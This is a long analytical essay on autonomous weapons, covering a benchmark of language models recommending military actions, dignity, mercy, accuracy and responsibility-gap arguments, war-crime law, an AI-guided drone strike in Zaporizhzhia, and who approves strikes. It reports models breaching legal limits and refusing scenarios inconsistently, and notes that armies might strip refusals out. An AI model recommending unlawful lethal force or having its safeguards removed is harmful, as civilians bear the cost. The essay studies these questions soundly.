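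*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on recommending a course of action in 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, with the names removed. Some scenarios involved human shields, or military objectives next to protected buildings. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law at 92.0 percent of the points where a legal limit applied, and GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied at 31.0 percent, and at only 7.5 percent after heavy compression to save memory. The small model's results matter for weapons because a drone that has lost its link can use only the model it carries. Most violations occurred because the model did not identify that a legal limit applied. Three of the nine models also scored the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers.

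Li and colleagues tested nine models in early 2026. The leading ones are more capable than the three Drinkall used, but the two tests differ too much for their scores to show a trend. The three studies support the claim that nobody has yet shown that software can reliably make these legal judgements. They do not show that people make better judgements, because none of the researchers gave officers the same tests.

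### Dignity

The dignity argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. It assumes that human life has a worth which anyone who takes it must be able to grasp. A machine can match a person to a pattern, but according to WILPF's *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), it cannot understand or respect the value of life. Letting it choose whom to kill therefore treats the victim as less than a person, even if the victim is an enemy soldier who could lawfully be shot.

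The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that people and states have a duty not to give a machine the power to start using lethal force unless humans have determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case".

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised the same concern in 2013. He warned in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that these weapons may be unacceptable because robots should not have the power of life and death over people. A summary by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2013) quotes his argument that if it is wrong in principle for a machine to make the decision to kill, no level of technical competence can justify it. According to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, Heyns told the UN Human Rights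 Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" and that taking any life deserves at least some deliberation. The ICRC says that delegating the decision also harms the people who use the weapon, by diminishing their moral agency.

Artillery is a serious problem for the argument from dignity. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away doesn't know who is in it, so nobody has deliberated about the particular soldier who dies. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim individually, artillery and most bombing violate it too. If it doesn't, it is unclear why an autonomous weapon violates it. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) lists Birnbacher and Pop among the scholars who have criticised the reliance on dignity.

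A defender can reply that a person decided to attack that trench and aimed the shell at it. With an autonomous weapon, the person decides only that somebody who fits a profile should die, and the machine selects who. Asaro's wording allows for this distinction, since it requires a human judgement that the force is legitimate but doesn't require the gunner to know each victim.

The reply is more convincing in some cases than in others. If a weapon watches a crowded street and picks out one man by the way he walks, a machine has singled him out for death, which artillery does not do. But when a commander releases an autonomous weapon over a trench that holds only enemy soldiers, the commander knows as much about the victims as a gunner shelling the trench would, and has made the same judgement about attacking them. It is hard to see why being killed by the autonomous weapon is then a greater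 indignity than being killed by a shell. One could accept that both are indignities and that armies should reduce them where they can, but dignity would then be one consideration among others and could not by itself support an absolute ban.

Dignity also fits awkwardly with the ICRC's proposed distinction between targeting people and targeting objects. Tanks and warships have crews, so a missile that picks out a warship by itself kills sailors whom no human selected, and the proposed treaty would allow it. The distinction makes legal sense because a warship's status is much more stable than a soldier's. But the ICRC has also defended its ban on autonomous weapons that target people on ethical grounds, as a way to safeguard humanity, and on those grounds the sailors seem to have the same complaint as soldiers on land.

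### Mercy and refusal

The law often permits soldiers to kill without requiring them to. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier asleep beside a truck, but may also choose to spare him. Soldiers can also refuse an order to shoot prisoners. A machine does neither unless somebody has designed it to, so replacing soldiers with machines removes a restraint that the rules do not supply. The ICRC similarly says that only humans can show mercy and compassion.

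The obvious objection to leaving the decision to soldiers is that they can be cruel as well as merciful. Some have killed prisoners in revenge, or fired at a car because they were frightened. Anyone who counts the lives saved by human feeling must also count the deaths it causes. A machine might even be able to operate with more restraint in one respect. Its owners can have it hold fire until someone shoots at it, because they risk only equipment, whereas a soldier who waited that long could be killed.

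However, atrocities also have causes other than anger and fear. *Crimes of dispassion*, an essay on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, points out that systematic violence has been a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. A massacre planned from above usually needs many participants, and any of them might refuse, delay or tell a journalist. A leader with enough obedient machines would need far fewer people. This version of the argument is more convincing because it doesn't assume that the average soldier is kind, only that some people will refuse and that those in power cannot be sure who.

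Software can refuse too, but the refusals seen so far don't resemble conscience. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18.4 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 declined 8.1 percent, yet Claude complied with the law more often. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to filters for sensitive topics. An army might also remove the refusals. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, reasoning that their questions concern lawful military conduct, and a military buyer would probably do the same.

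### The argument from greater accuracy

The opposing case begins with the people killed by mistake, who gain nothing from the fact that a human made the error. Soldiers make errors partly because they are afraid, angry or exhausted, and machines have none of these weaknesses. If a machine would hit the wrong people less often, insisting on a human decision means accepting deaths that the machine would have prevented. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that some therefore conclude that restricting such weapons would itself be ethically problematic.

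In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin presented a design meant to make autonomous weapons more reliable ethical agents than human soldiers, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) note in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that drone pilots, despite their distance from the battlefield, also suffer fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and lead to mistakes. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace research group, argues in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* that well-designed autonomous weapons in the hands of experienced operators could improve the ethical use of force, and that a ban would be counterproductive.

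Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and reasons well, and that any machine looks bad by that standard. This is a fair criticism of the ICRC's claim about surrender, which compares a machine's likely failures with human ability at its best.

The same criticism applies to enthusiasts if they compare real soldiers with an idealised machine. Bo, replying to Heller, disputes both the "Humans vs. AWS" comparison and the claim that autonomous weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy. People remain involved in using an autonomous weapon, since they design the target profile, choose the area and decide when to launch. These weapons also have to work against an enemy who is trying to defeat them, and the ICRC cites hacking, false signals and other deception as reasons they are less reliable in war than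 in peacetime.

Supporters of the argument can accept all of this, because they claim only that people should use the machine if it is more accurate in the conditions where it will fight. They still lack evidence that it is more accurate in attacks on people. They also need to consider how many attacks there will be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops. Deaths could then rise even if the rate of error fell.

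### A platoon in Khowst

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) shows some of the difficulty through a soldier's account of his own mistake. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers watching through powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

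Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat on the ground. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and telling which takes an understanding of intent and social cues. Ramos calls this the "judgment gap" and expects that more data and computing power will not close it. Li and colleagues' results fit part of his argument. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions fell from 0.94 in open terrain to 0.80 in cities, and all the other models did worse in cities too. But the scenarios were written descriptions, and people may also do worse in cities.

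As testimony, the account shows that a trained leader with air support, good communications and several agreeing reports can still make a nearly fatal mistake. It also shows that agreement between sources can mislead. The intercepts may have led the snipers and gunners to expect to see the enemy, and if so, the three reports were not independent. A machine that relied on the same reports might have made the same error.

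One case cannot show how often such mistakes happen or whether a machine would make fewer. It also does not support the judgement gap, since human judgement was present and failed. Taken alone, the incident fits the argument from accuracy at least as well as it fits Ramos's. He bases his case for human decision on his reasoning about clutter and intent, and on wider combat experience that readers cannot check from this one event.

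### What better machines would change

CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), a commentary from a Washington think tank, warned that technical progress could undermine any rule based on the current state of technology. Part of the legal argument has this weakness. If tests showed that a weapon recognised surrender better than infantry do, the claim that machines cannot make such judgements would be much weaker. The premise that legal duties belong to people would still stand, but it would then require only that a person decide, on good evidence, where and when to rely on the machine.

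Technical progress strengthens the accuracy argument most. Heyns's form of the dignity argument doesn't depend on what machines can do. The version based on what machines can understand is less secure, because it would fail against a machine that grasped the worth of a life, though higher accuracy would not be evidence of such understanding. Better machines would not answer the worry that machines won't refuse orders, and they might make it worse, since a machine that carries out orders more reliably is more useful to someone planning a massacre.

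Opinion research has begun to separate these kinds of opposition. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking, for example, whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It deliberately leaves out opposition that depends on results, such as how well a weapon protects civilians. Only people with this second kind of objection would have reason to change their minds after seeing good test results.

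### One hundred strikes

Suppose that in 100 planned strikes against enemy fighters, a human process would hit the wrong people in 4 and an autonomous weapon in 2. Assume that these are the true long-run rates and that each mistaken strike kills the same number of people. In practice, researchers would need about 1,100 strikes by each process to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards.

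The accuracy argument favours the machine because it spares the victims of two strikes. Supporters of that argument could add that the duty to take precautions also supports using the machine, because the duty covers the choice of weapon.

The two rates are not enough for someone who accepts the legal argument, because a low average does not show that the person who launched the weapon had good reason to think each strike lawful. The rates also count only mistaken identity, so they leave out strikes that hit the right target but killed too many bystanders. If the launch conditions were tight enough to justify the person's judgement in advance, the machine could meet the legal objection as well as the human process could.

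Someone who accepts the dignity argument objects to all 100 of the machine's strikes, including the 98 that hit enemy fighters, and would object even if it made no errors. On Heyns's reasoning, no number of lives saved could change that. A more moderate defender might keep the human process if it made 4 errors to the machine's 2, but give it up if it made 40.

The mercy argument concerns people whom the figures leave out. Besides the 100 strikes they carried out, human crews might have called off five attacks on lawful targets because they saw no need to kill. The machine might have carried out those five. The number of strikes could also grow if machines made attacking cheaper and safer. At an error rate of 2 percent, 300 machine strikes would hit the wrong people six times, compared with four times in 100 strikes by the human process.

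The comparison changes again if the machine's errors are clustered. Suppose 10 of the 100 strikes are in farming villages, and both of the machine's errors occur there because it sometimes mistakes long tools for rifles. Its error rate is then 20 percent in the villages and zero elsewhere, while the human rate is 4 percent everywhere. A force that knew this could use people in the villages and the machine everywhere else, and would expect only 0.4 errors in 100 strikes. Without that knowledge, it might send the machine to a region where half the strikes are in villages, and the machine would hit the wrong people in 10 of every 100 strikes. The villagers also have a complaint about fairness, since the machine makes everyone else safer but exposes them to five times the risk they would face if people made the decisions.

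To find such a cluster, someone must be able to explain the errors. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects its users cannot understand, predict or explain to "blind firing", and would ban it whatever its average error rate. A supporter of the machine could answer that soldiers often can't explain their mistakes accurately either, and that a well-tested error rate is itself a kind of prediction. That is reasonable while the war resembles the tests, but the enemy will try to change the conditions, for example by disguising military vehicles as civilian ones. Every copy of the weapon may also share the same fault, whereas a tired crew's mistake usually affects only that crew's strikes. If nobody knows why the two errors happened, a commander has no good reason to expect only two in the next 100 strikes once the fighting moves somewhere new.

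## Who is responsible when a strike kills the wrong people

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people who disagree about machines that kill sometimes use different ones. A mistake that involves no AI is enough to show how these meanings differ.

Suppose an air force bombs a building that its files list as an enemy barracks. The enemy moved out four months ago, and the building is now a clinic. Six patients die. The pilot hit the building her orders specified. An analyst should have compared the file with a recent satellite image, but skipped the check because his shift was ending. The colonel in charge of the targeting unit had assumed command three days before the strike and had no reason to suspect a problem.

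The pilot and the analyst both helped to cause the deaths, but someone can cause harm without being at fault. A person deserves blame only for a wrong that they could have avoided and should have known to avoid, so the analyst deserves some blame and the pilot deserves none. Criminal liability is narrower still, because a court must find every element of a defined offence. The analyst probably committed no war crime, because he sincerely believed that the building was a barracks, but a military court might convict him of neglecting his duty.

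The colonel did not cause the deaths and deserves no blame for them, but must still explain what happened, correct the procedure and perhaps give up the job. Australia's defence policy on AI includes a version of this duty to answer for one's post. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), each AI-enabled function must have an identifiable Accountable Officer, officers must document every delegation, and nobody can transfer accountability to a technology.

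The state must repair the harm done by its breaches of international law, and the acts of its armed forces count as its own. Here the air force failed to take a feasible precaution, so the state owes reparation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. If the analyst had made the check and the image had shown nothing unusual, there might have been no breach and no legal duty to pay, although the families' loss would be the same.

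### The responsibility gap

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how people usually hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible for what it does, and sometimes the manufacturer if the machine departs from its specification. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this practice breaks down for machines that learn. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A learning machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, so on Matthias's account nobody can predict its behaviour, even in principle. Some of its actions will then fall into a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm although it seems that somebody should be. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) classes Matthias among the "fatalists", who think that nothing can close the gap.

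Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to weapons. His example is an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The machine has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but they do not justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly take the pilot's place runs roughly as follows:

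1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly bear the blame, because they built the machine to make its own choices and may have warned the buyer that some would be bad.
3. The commander cannot fairly bear it either, having neither predicted nor controlled the choice to bomb these soldiers.
4. The machine cannot bear it, because punishing something that cannot suffer makes no sense.
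5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.

It would therefore be unethical to use such weapons in war.

The claims about the programmers and the commander are convincing only if the machine is very independent. When a heat-seeking missile follows the wrong engine, people call it a malfunction and ask whether someone built or fired the missile carelessly. Sparrow's argument requires a machine independent enough that its makers and users are not responsible for its choices, but not so much like a person that it could be responsible itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal as Sparrow's paper, argues that this combination is incoherent, because anything that makes genuine decisions would also be responsible for them. That conclusion is hasty, since dogs and small children make choices but are not fit to stand trial. However, people would still hold an owner responsible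 for letting a dog loose in a playground, even though the dog made its own choices there.

Sparrow has since become more cautious. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he concedes that the case for treating these weapons as evil in themselves has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, but he still finds it strong enough to support a ban.

### Replies to the gap argument

The most direct reply is that the commander chose to take the risk. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) points out that the commander could have left the weapon switched off. The commander could also have foreseen that a weapon acting alone might make errors, even if nobody could have foreseen this particular one. A driver who sets off with bad brakes doesn't know whom the car will hit, but is to blame when it hits someone.

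This reply works well for reckless launches. If the tests were poor, or the area was full of civilians, the commander deserves blame for launching. But suppose the tests were thorough, the area appeared empty, and the weapon still killed a shepherd. Then the commander took a reasonable risk, which is not normally wrong. The commander may have accepted responsibility by launching, but only in the sense of a duty to answer for the result, since the commander did nothing that deserves punishment.

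Another reply is that responsibility can be shared. Hepworth and colleagues place accountability at the level of the whole military unit, where existing regulation and doctrine already assign duties, instead of asking what one operator could control. This fits cases in which several people were slightly careless and their faults together explain the death, as when an engineer leaves a weakness out of the manual, a trainer skips an exercise, and a commander launches in unsuitable weather. But if nobody was careless, there is no blame to divide. Sharing can also dilute responsibility until it no longer affects anyone's behaviour, a danger that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* raises about autonomous agents in general.

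Some philosophers deny that someone must be to blame for every death that looks wrongful. Soldiers and civilians die in war through accidents, faulty shells and reasonable mistakes, and few people think such deaths alone make a war unjust. On this view, the duty of armed forces to those at risk is to keep the risk low and distribute it fairly. This seems to be a sound objection to Sparrow's first premise if that premise requires a responsible person for each death. It does not defeat the weaker premise that an army must sometimes be able to hold someone responsible, because an army that never could, however many civilians its weapons killed, would have little reason to improve them.

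Large organisations also produce harms without clear culprits, and did so long before machine learning. In the clinic example, the analyst's lapse gave people someone to blame. Without it, the building might have stayed on the target list because one office stored the images, another kept the list, and neither had the job of comparing them. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons would then have to consider whether it also rules out large air forces. The similarity doesn't make the gap in responsibility acceptable in either case, but it suggests a remedy for both, which is to give someone the job of comparing the images with the list before a strike.

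### What makes a mistaken strike a crime

Whether a court could convict someone for a strike is a separate question from whether they deserve blame. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. Prosecutors must prove that the accused directed an attack, that its target was civilians taking no direct part in hostilities, and that the accused meant to target them. They must also prove that the attack was connected to an armed conflict and that the accused knew the facts that made it an armed conflict. Attacking civilian objects is a separate crime, as is launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack*, an analysis by a Ukrainian war-crimes documentation initiative, notes that liability extends to those who order, induce or intentionally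 facilitate a crime.

Most cases over mistaken strikes fail on the mental element. The statute's general rule requires a person to act with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, that means wanting to cause it or being aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A pilot who mistakes a wedding party for an armed convoy intends to kill fighters, and so lacks the intent to attack civilians. This is true even if the mistake was unreasonable, as long as the pilot really made it.

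International courts have differed on recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read their own statute more strictly. Carelessness without awareness of the risk is not enough under either approach.

A strike that killed at least 175 people, most of them children, at a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from a war crime. Initial investigations pointed to outdated intelligence. The school had once been part of a military base, but a wall separated the two by 2016, and recent satellite images showed play areas and sports fields. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher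 Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks this failure was so obvious that it would be hard to argue that those responsible neither intended such an attack nor knowingly risked one.

That inference may be too strong for some of the people involved. Someone who knew the file was ten years old and decided not to look at a newer image may well have accepted the risk, but someone who received a target marked "verified" may never have thought of it. Each person can more easily make an honest mistake when the institution around them fails more completely.

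Intent is much easier to prove when attacks form a pattern. A crew might plausibly claim to have mistaken one cyclist for a soldier, but such a mistake cannot explain a campaign lasting months. A commission of inquiry reporting to the UN Human Rights Council (2025) examined Russian drone attacks in Ukraine's Kherson region that had hit many civilian targets over more than ten months. Telegram channels that posted about the attacks threatened more across an area they called a "red zone". The commission found that the attacks amounted to the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians and to murder as a crime against humanity.

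### Commanders and machine subordinates

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, and that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly. Prosecutors must also show that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crime or about to commit it, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for prosecution.

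The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard might cover a commander who ignored reports that an AI weapon kept mistaking tractors for tanks. In the Blaškić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges ruled that commanders are liable only if they had information that put them on notice of their subordinates' crimes. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) accepts that the Rome Statute's standard is deliberately broader, but warns that anyone who relies on it cannot cite Blaškić as authority.

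A bigger obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A machine has no criminal intent, so however terrible its attack, it commits no crime for which its commander could be liable. The law also assumes that subordinates are people, who can understand an order, disobey it, fear punishment and stand trial. A commander can ground a faulty drone or have engineers rewrite its software, but cannot refer it for prosecution. Devitt argues that military units, "whether human or machine", must be under the command of a member of the armed forces. That makes sense as a rule about who gives orders, but it doesn't make a machine a subordinate capable of crime. Judges could not easily extend the doctrine to machines either, because the Rome Statute forbids them to extend crimes by analogy.

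Commanders can still be liable when an attack is carried out by a machine. If a soldier deliberately sends an autonomous drone to attack a market, the soldier is an ordinary subordinate and the doctrine of command responsibility applies as usual. A commander who personally launches a weapon at civilians is liable as the attacker, however the weapon is guided.

Such cases are harder to prove when there is a delay between authorisation and attack. A commander who authorises a weapon on Monday can deny having known what it would do on Thursday. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* calls this "temporal displacement". The denial is weaker if investigators have a record of what the commander knew on Monday, including the weapon's test results and who was likely to be in the area.

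### The moral crumple zone

Besides the danger of a responsibility gap, which would leave nobody to blame, there is a danger that people will blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to an accident takes the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its designers. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

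One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in an emergency. Blaming the crash only on "pilot error" leaves out the decisions that made those errors likely.

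An operator in a crumple zone can be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber's software had failed to identify Herzberg correctly, and the company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, but prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver was the only person to face criminal punishment.

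The officer who approves a machine's proposed target within seconds is in a similar position. If the target turns out to be a civilian, that officer's name is on the approval. The superior who demanded a hundred approvals a day and the official who bought software that displays no sources are harder to identify. A rule that a human must approve every strike can therefore make it easy to assign blame without ensuring that the blame is fair. Australia's requirement for a named officer could help if the officer is senior enough to withdraw a bad system. Otherwise, the officer would be chosen in advance to take the blame for a system they had no power to withdraw.

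### Making the state pay

Under international law, states are responsible for what their armed forces do, so a state can be held responsible even if no guilty individual is identified. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that this applies no matter who or what carried out the attack, as long as the armed forces fielded the system. Victims must still show that the state broke a rule. Whether it broke the rules on precautions depends on what the attackers knew and could feasibly have done, and the evidence is usually in the attackers' classified files.

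In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must compensate the victim, even if no crime was committed. Crootof worried that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Under her proposal, the state that used the weapon would have to pay for such serious violations of the law of armed conflict, without proof of individual fault. In 2022 she extended the idea to all weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks. Under this broader version, the families in the clinic example would receive compensation whether or not the analyst had checked the image.

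Domestic law imposes liability without fault for some dangerous activities. A company that uses explosives may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it took every care, partly because it gains from the blasting and can best reduce the damage. The same reasoning applies to armed forces. A state that pays for every mistaken strike has a reason to buy better sensors, and nobody needs to prove which officer should have insisted on them.

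The proposal has weaknesses. A rich state might treat payments as a running cost and change nothing. Having to pay for every error they admit would also give states a reason not to admit errors or look for them. Above all, states would have to agree to a system that costs them money, and a court would need the power to enforce it. Compensation cannot replace punishment where someone acted deliberately, so war torts would have to supplement criminal law. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants states to have enforceable duties and the companies that build these weapons to be liable, and objects that the latest UN text gives companies no responsibility.

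### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The fullest account is a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Ukrainian experts and officers told Kramer that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. The Insider identifies the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On the evening of the strike, the emergency service had counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe.

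The evidence that software guided the drone is good but comes mostly from one side. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that about six drones flew together and that none transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers with unencrypted code that indicated what the drones were to look for. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The published report did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so outsiders must rely on Ukrainian investigators to know what was inside it.

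Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the case to argue that law based on intent is failing. "Who intended those deaths?" he asks, since the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. But by Kramer's account they also selected the station, and deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime even if the attacker has no particular victim in mind. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at recruitment centres. If that is true and the station had no military use, the operators' intent is much clearer than in most mistaken strikes. A defence lawyer could argue that they believed Ukrainian military vehicles refuelled there. That defence would depend on what they knew when they chose the station, just as it would if a pilot had flown the drone.

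The drone crashed before it reached the tanks, rather than selecting the wrong victims as Sparrow's aircraft does. The closest comparison is a missile that misses, except that these operators could not call the drone back.

The reply that people accepted a known risk therefore applies fully. Whoever sent an experimental, explosive drone to a petrol station in a city could foresee that it might kill bystanders, whether it hit the tanks or missed them. It also makes sense to share responsibility among the planners who chose the station, the developers who trained the software to recognise propane tanks, and the crew who launched the drone. Their superiors could bear command responsibility in the ordinary way, because the subordinates were people. Nvidia's share looks much smaller. The company describes the computer as a consumer product for students, developers and startups, and says it does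 not sell the computer in Russia, though resellers do.

Neither of the other replies adds much. People chose to attack a civilian site, so there is no need to argue that some deaths have no culprit. The comparison with large organisations mainly explains why outsiders cannot identify the individuals. T4P says that investigators of a piloted attack must establish who was flying the drone and what that person knew. Here they would have to establish who programmed the route, which is probably in Russian military records. If Russia ever held someone responsible, the launch crew would be the convenient choice, even if a headquarters had picked the station. Russia would already owe reparation for an unlawful attack, so a war-torts treaty would change little unless it included a way to make Russia pay.

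The gap would be more serious if the operators had sent a thoroughly tested drone to an isolated army fuel depot, along a route that avoided the city, and an unforeseeable fault had carried it to the same wall. Nobody would have intended to attack anything civilian, and the operators would have taken a reasonable risk, so a criminal court would have no one to convict. The state might have broken no rule either. Of the remedies discussed here, only Crootof's broader version of war torts would entitle the three families to compensation. They would be in the same position if an ordinary missile had gone off course because of a hidden crack in its fin.

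## Who may approve a strike, and who may object

A commander approves a strike under authority that superiors have granted and can limit or take back. Lawyers may advise against the strike, and the crew must refuse to carry it out if it is plainly a crime. Whether these arrangements prevent bad strikes depends largely on who can approve them and how safely others can object.

### How superiors grant and limit authority

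Superiors who delegate the power to approve strikes remain responsible for how their subordinates use it. Each level of command may add restrictions but cannot lift those set by a higher level.

Who must approve a strike depends on the target, the place and the risk. Suppose a force is fighting insurgents near a border. A company commander might approve mortar fire at fighters in open ground, while an air strike on a house might need a brigade commander's approval. The commander of the whole force might keep decisions about striking bridges, because the force will need the bridges later. An attack on a power station might need the defence minister's approval, and a strike across the border might need the prime minister's, since it could start another war. A high forecast of civilian deaths can also mean that someone more senior must decide. Unlike these approvals of particular strikes, the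 Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons covers a type of weapon before anyone uses it.

Rules of engagement also determine what makes a person a target. Some rules let soldiers attack any identified member of an enemy force, even one who is asleep. Others let them attack only people who are doing something hostile or clearly about to. A rule based on membership relies mostly on the analysts who decide who is a member, while a rule based on conduct relies on the soldier who can see what the person is doing.

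Self-defence is the main exception to the need for approval. American units may defend themselves without asking permission, because a patrol under fire cannot wait for headquarters to reply. For defensive air strikes, however, the regional military command typically gives authorisation when American or designated partner forces are in imminent danger, without needing White House approval, according to CBS News.

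The exception is necessary, but it relies heavily on one person's judgement of a threat. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, American officers believed that a man in a white car was about to bomb the airport. The military announced that it had carried out a self-defence strike, but later admitted that the man was an aid worker and that the missile had killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

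Governments also use "self-defence" to mean a state's right under the UN Charter to respond to an armed attack. That right is a legal ground for a state to use force abroad, but it doesn't permit a drone crew to fire without approval.

### Deciding in the capital or in the field

Officials in a capital can raise questions that a unit in the field may not think of. For example, killing a particular man might anger a neighbouring government or end the career of an informant who reports on him. Analysts at another agency may doubt that he is the right man. Senior officials also have less at stake in the local battle, so they may find it easier to say no.

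But they work from summaries and they take time. If a car stops for 20 minutes and approval takes 40, the chance is lost, or someone strikes later on outdated information. In Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, a defence official gave delay as part of the reason for loosening the American rules in 2025. Military leaders thought the previous White House was too involved, which slowed responses to urgent targets. The official gave no figures for how many targets escaped, or how many of them turned out to be the wrong people.

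A nearby commander can act quickly and may know that the men on a certain roof are always there at prayer time. But the commander may also share the assumptions that made those men look hostile. If a hundred commanders can approve strikes, they will probably apply the same standard rather differently.

Giving different questions to different people removes much of this conflict. Officials can examine whether a man is a lawful target weeks ahead, because the answer changes slowly. The people watching his car are best placed to judge whether he is alone in it, since that changes by the minute. Adding levels of approval helps less when officials at every level read the same file, because a mistake in it then misleads them all.

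### American rules away from declared battlefields

The United States has several times changed who may approve strikes. Since 2013, three presidential policies have governed strikes on suspected terrorists in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. All three are stricter than the law of armed conflict in some respects, but a president can change them without asking Congress.

Under Barack Obama, the U.S. government's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) applied outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities". The president approved operational plans. To add a named person to a plan, an agency such as the Pentagon wrote a profile that noted gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment, lawyers reviewed the case, and deputies from eight departments and agencies discussed it. The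 head of the nominating agency could then approve the killing if the other agency heads all agreed and the president had been told. The head of the nominating agency could not delegate this power. The president decided if the agency heads disagreed or if the target was American.

Before striking, the agency needed "near certainty" both that the right person was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. It also had to conclude that capture was not feasible and that the person posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. The policy set no numerical threshold for near certainty. It excluded from "non-combatants" anyone whom the United States could target in national self-defence, so the protection it gave depended on whom the government considered targetable.

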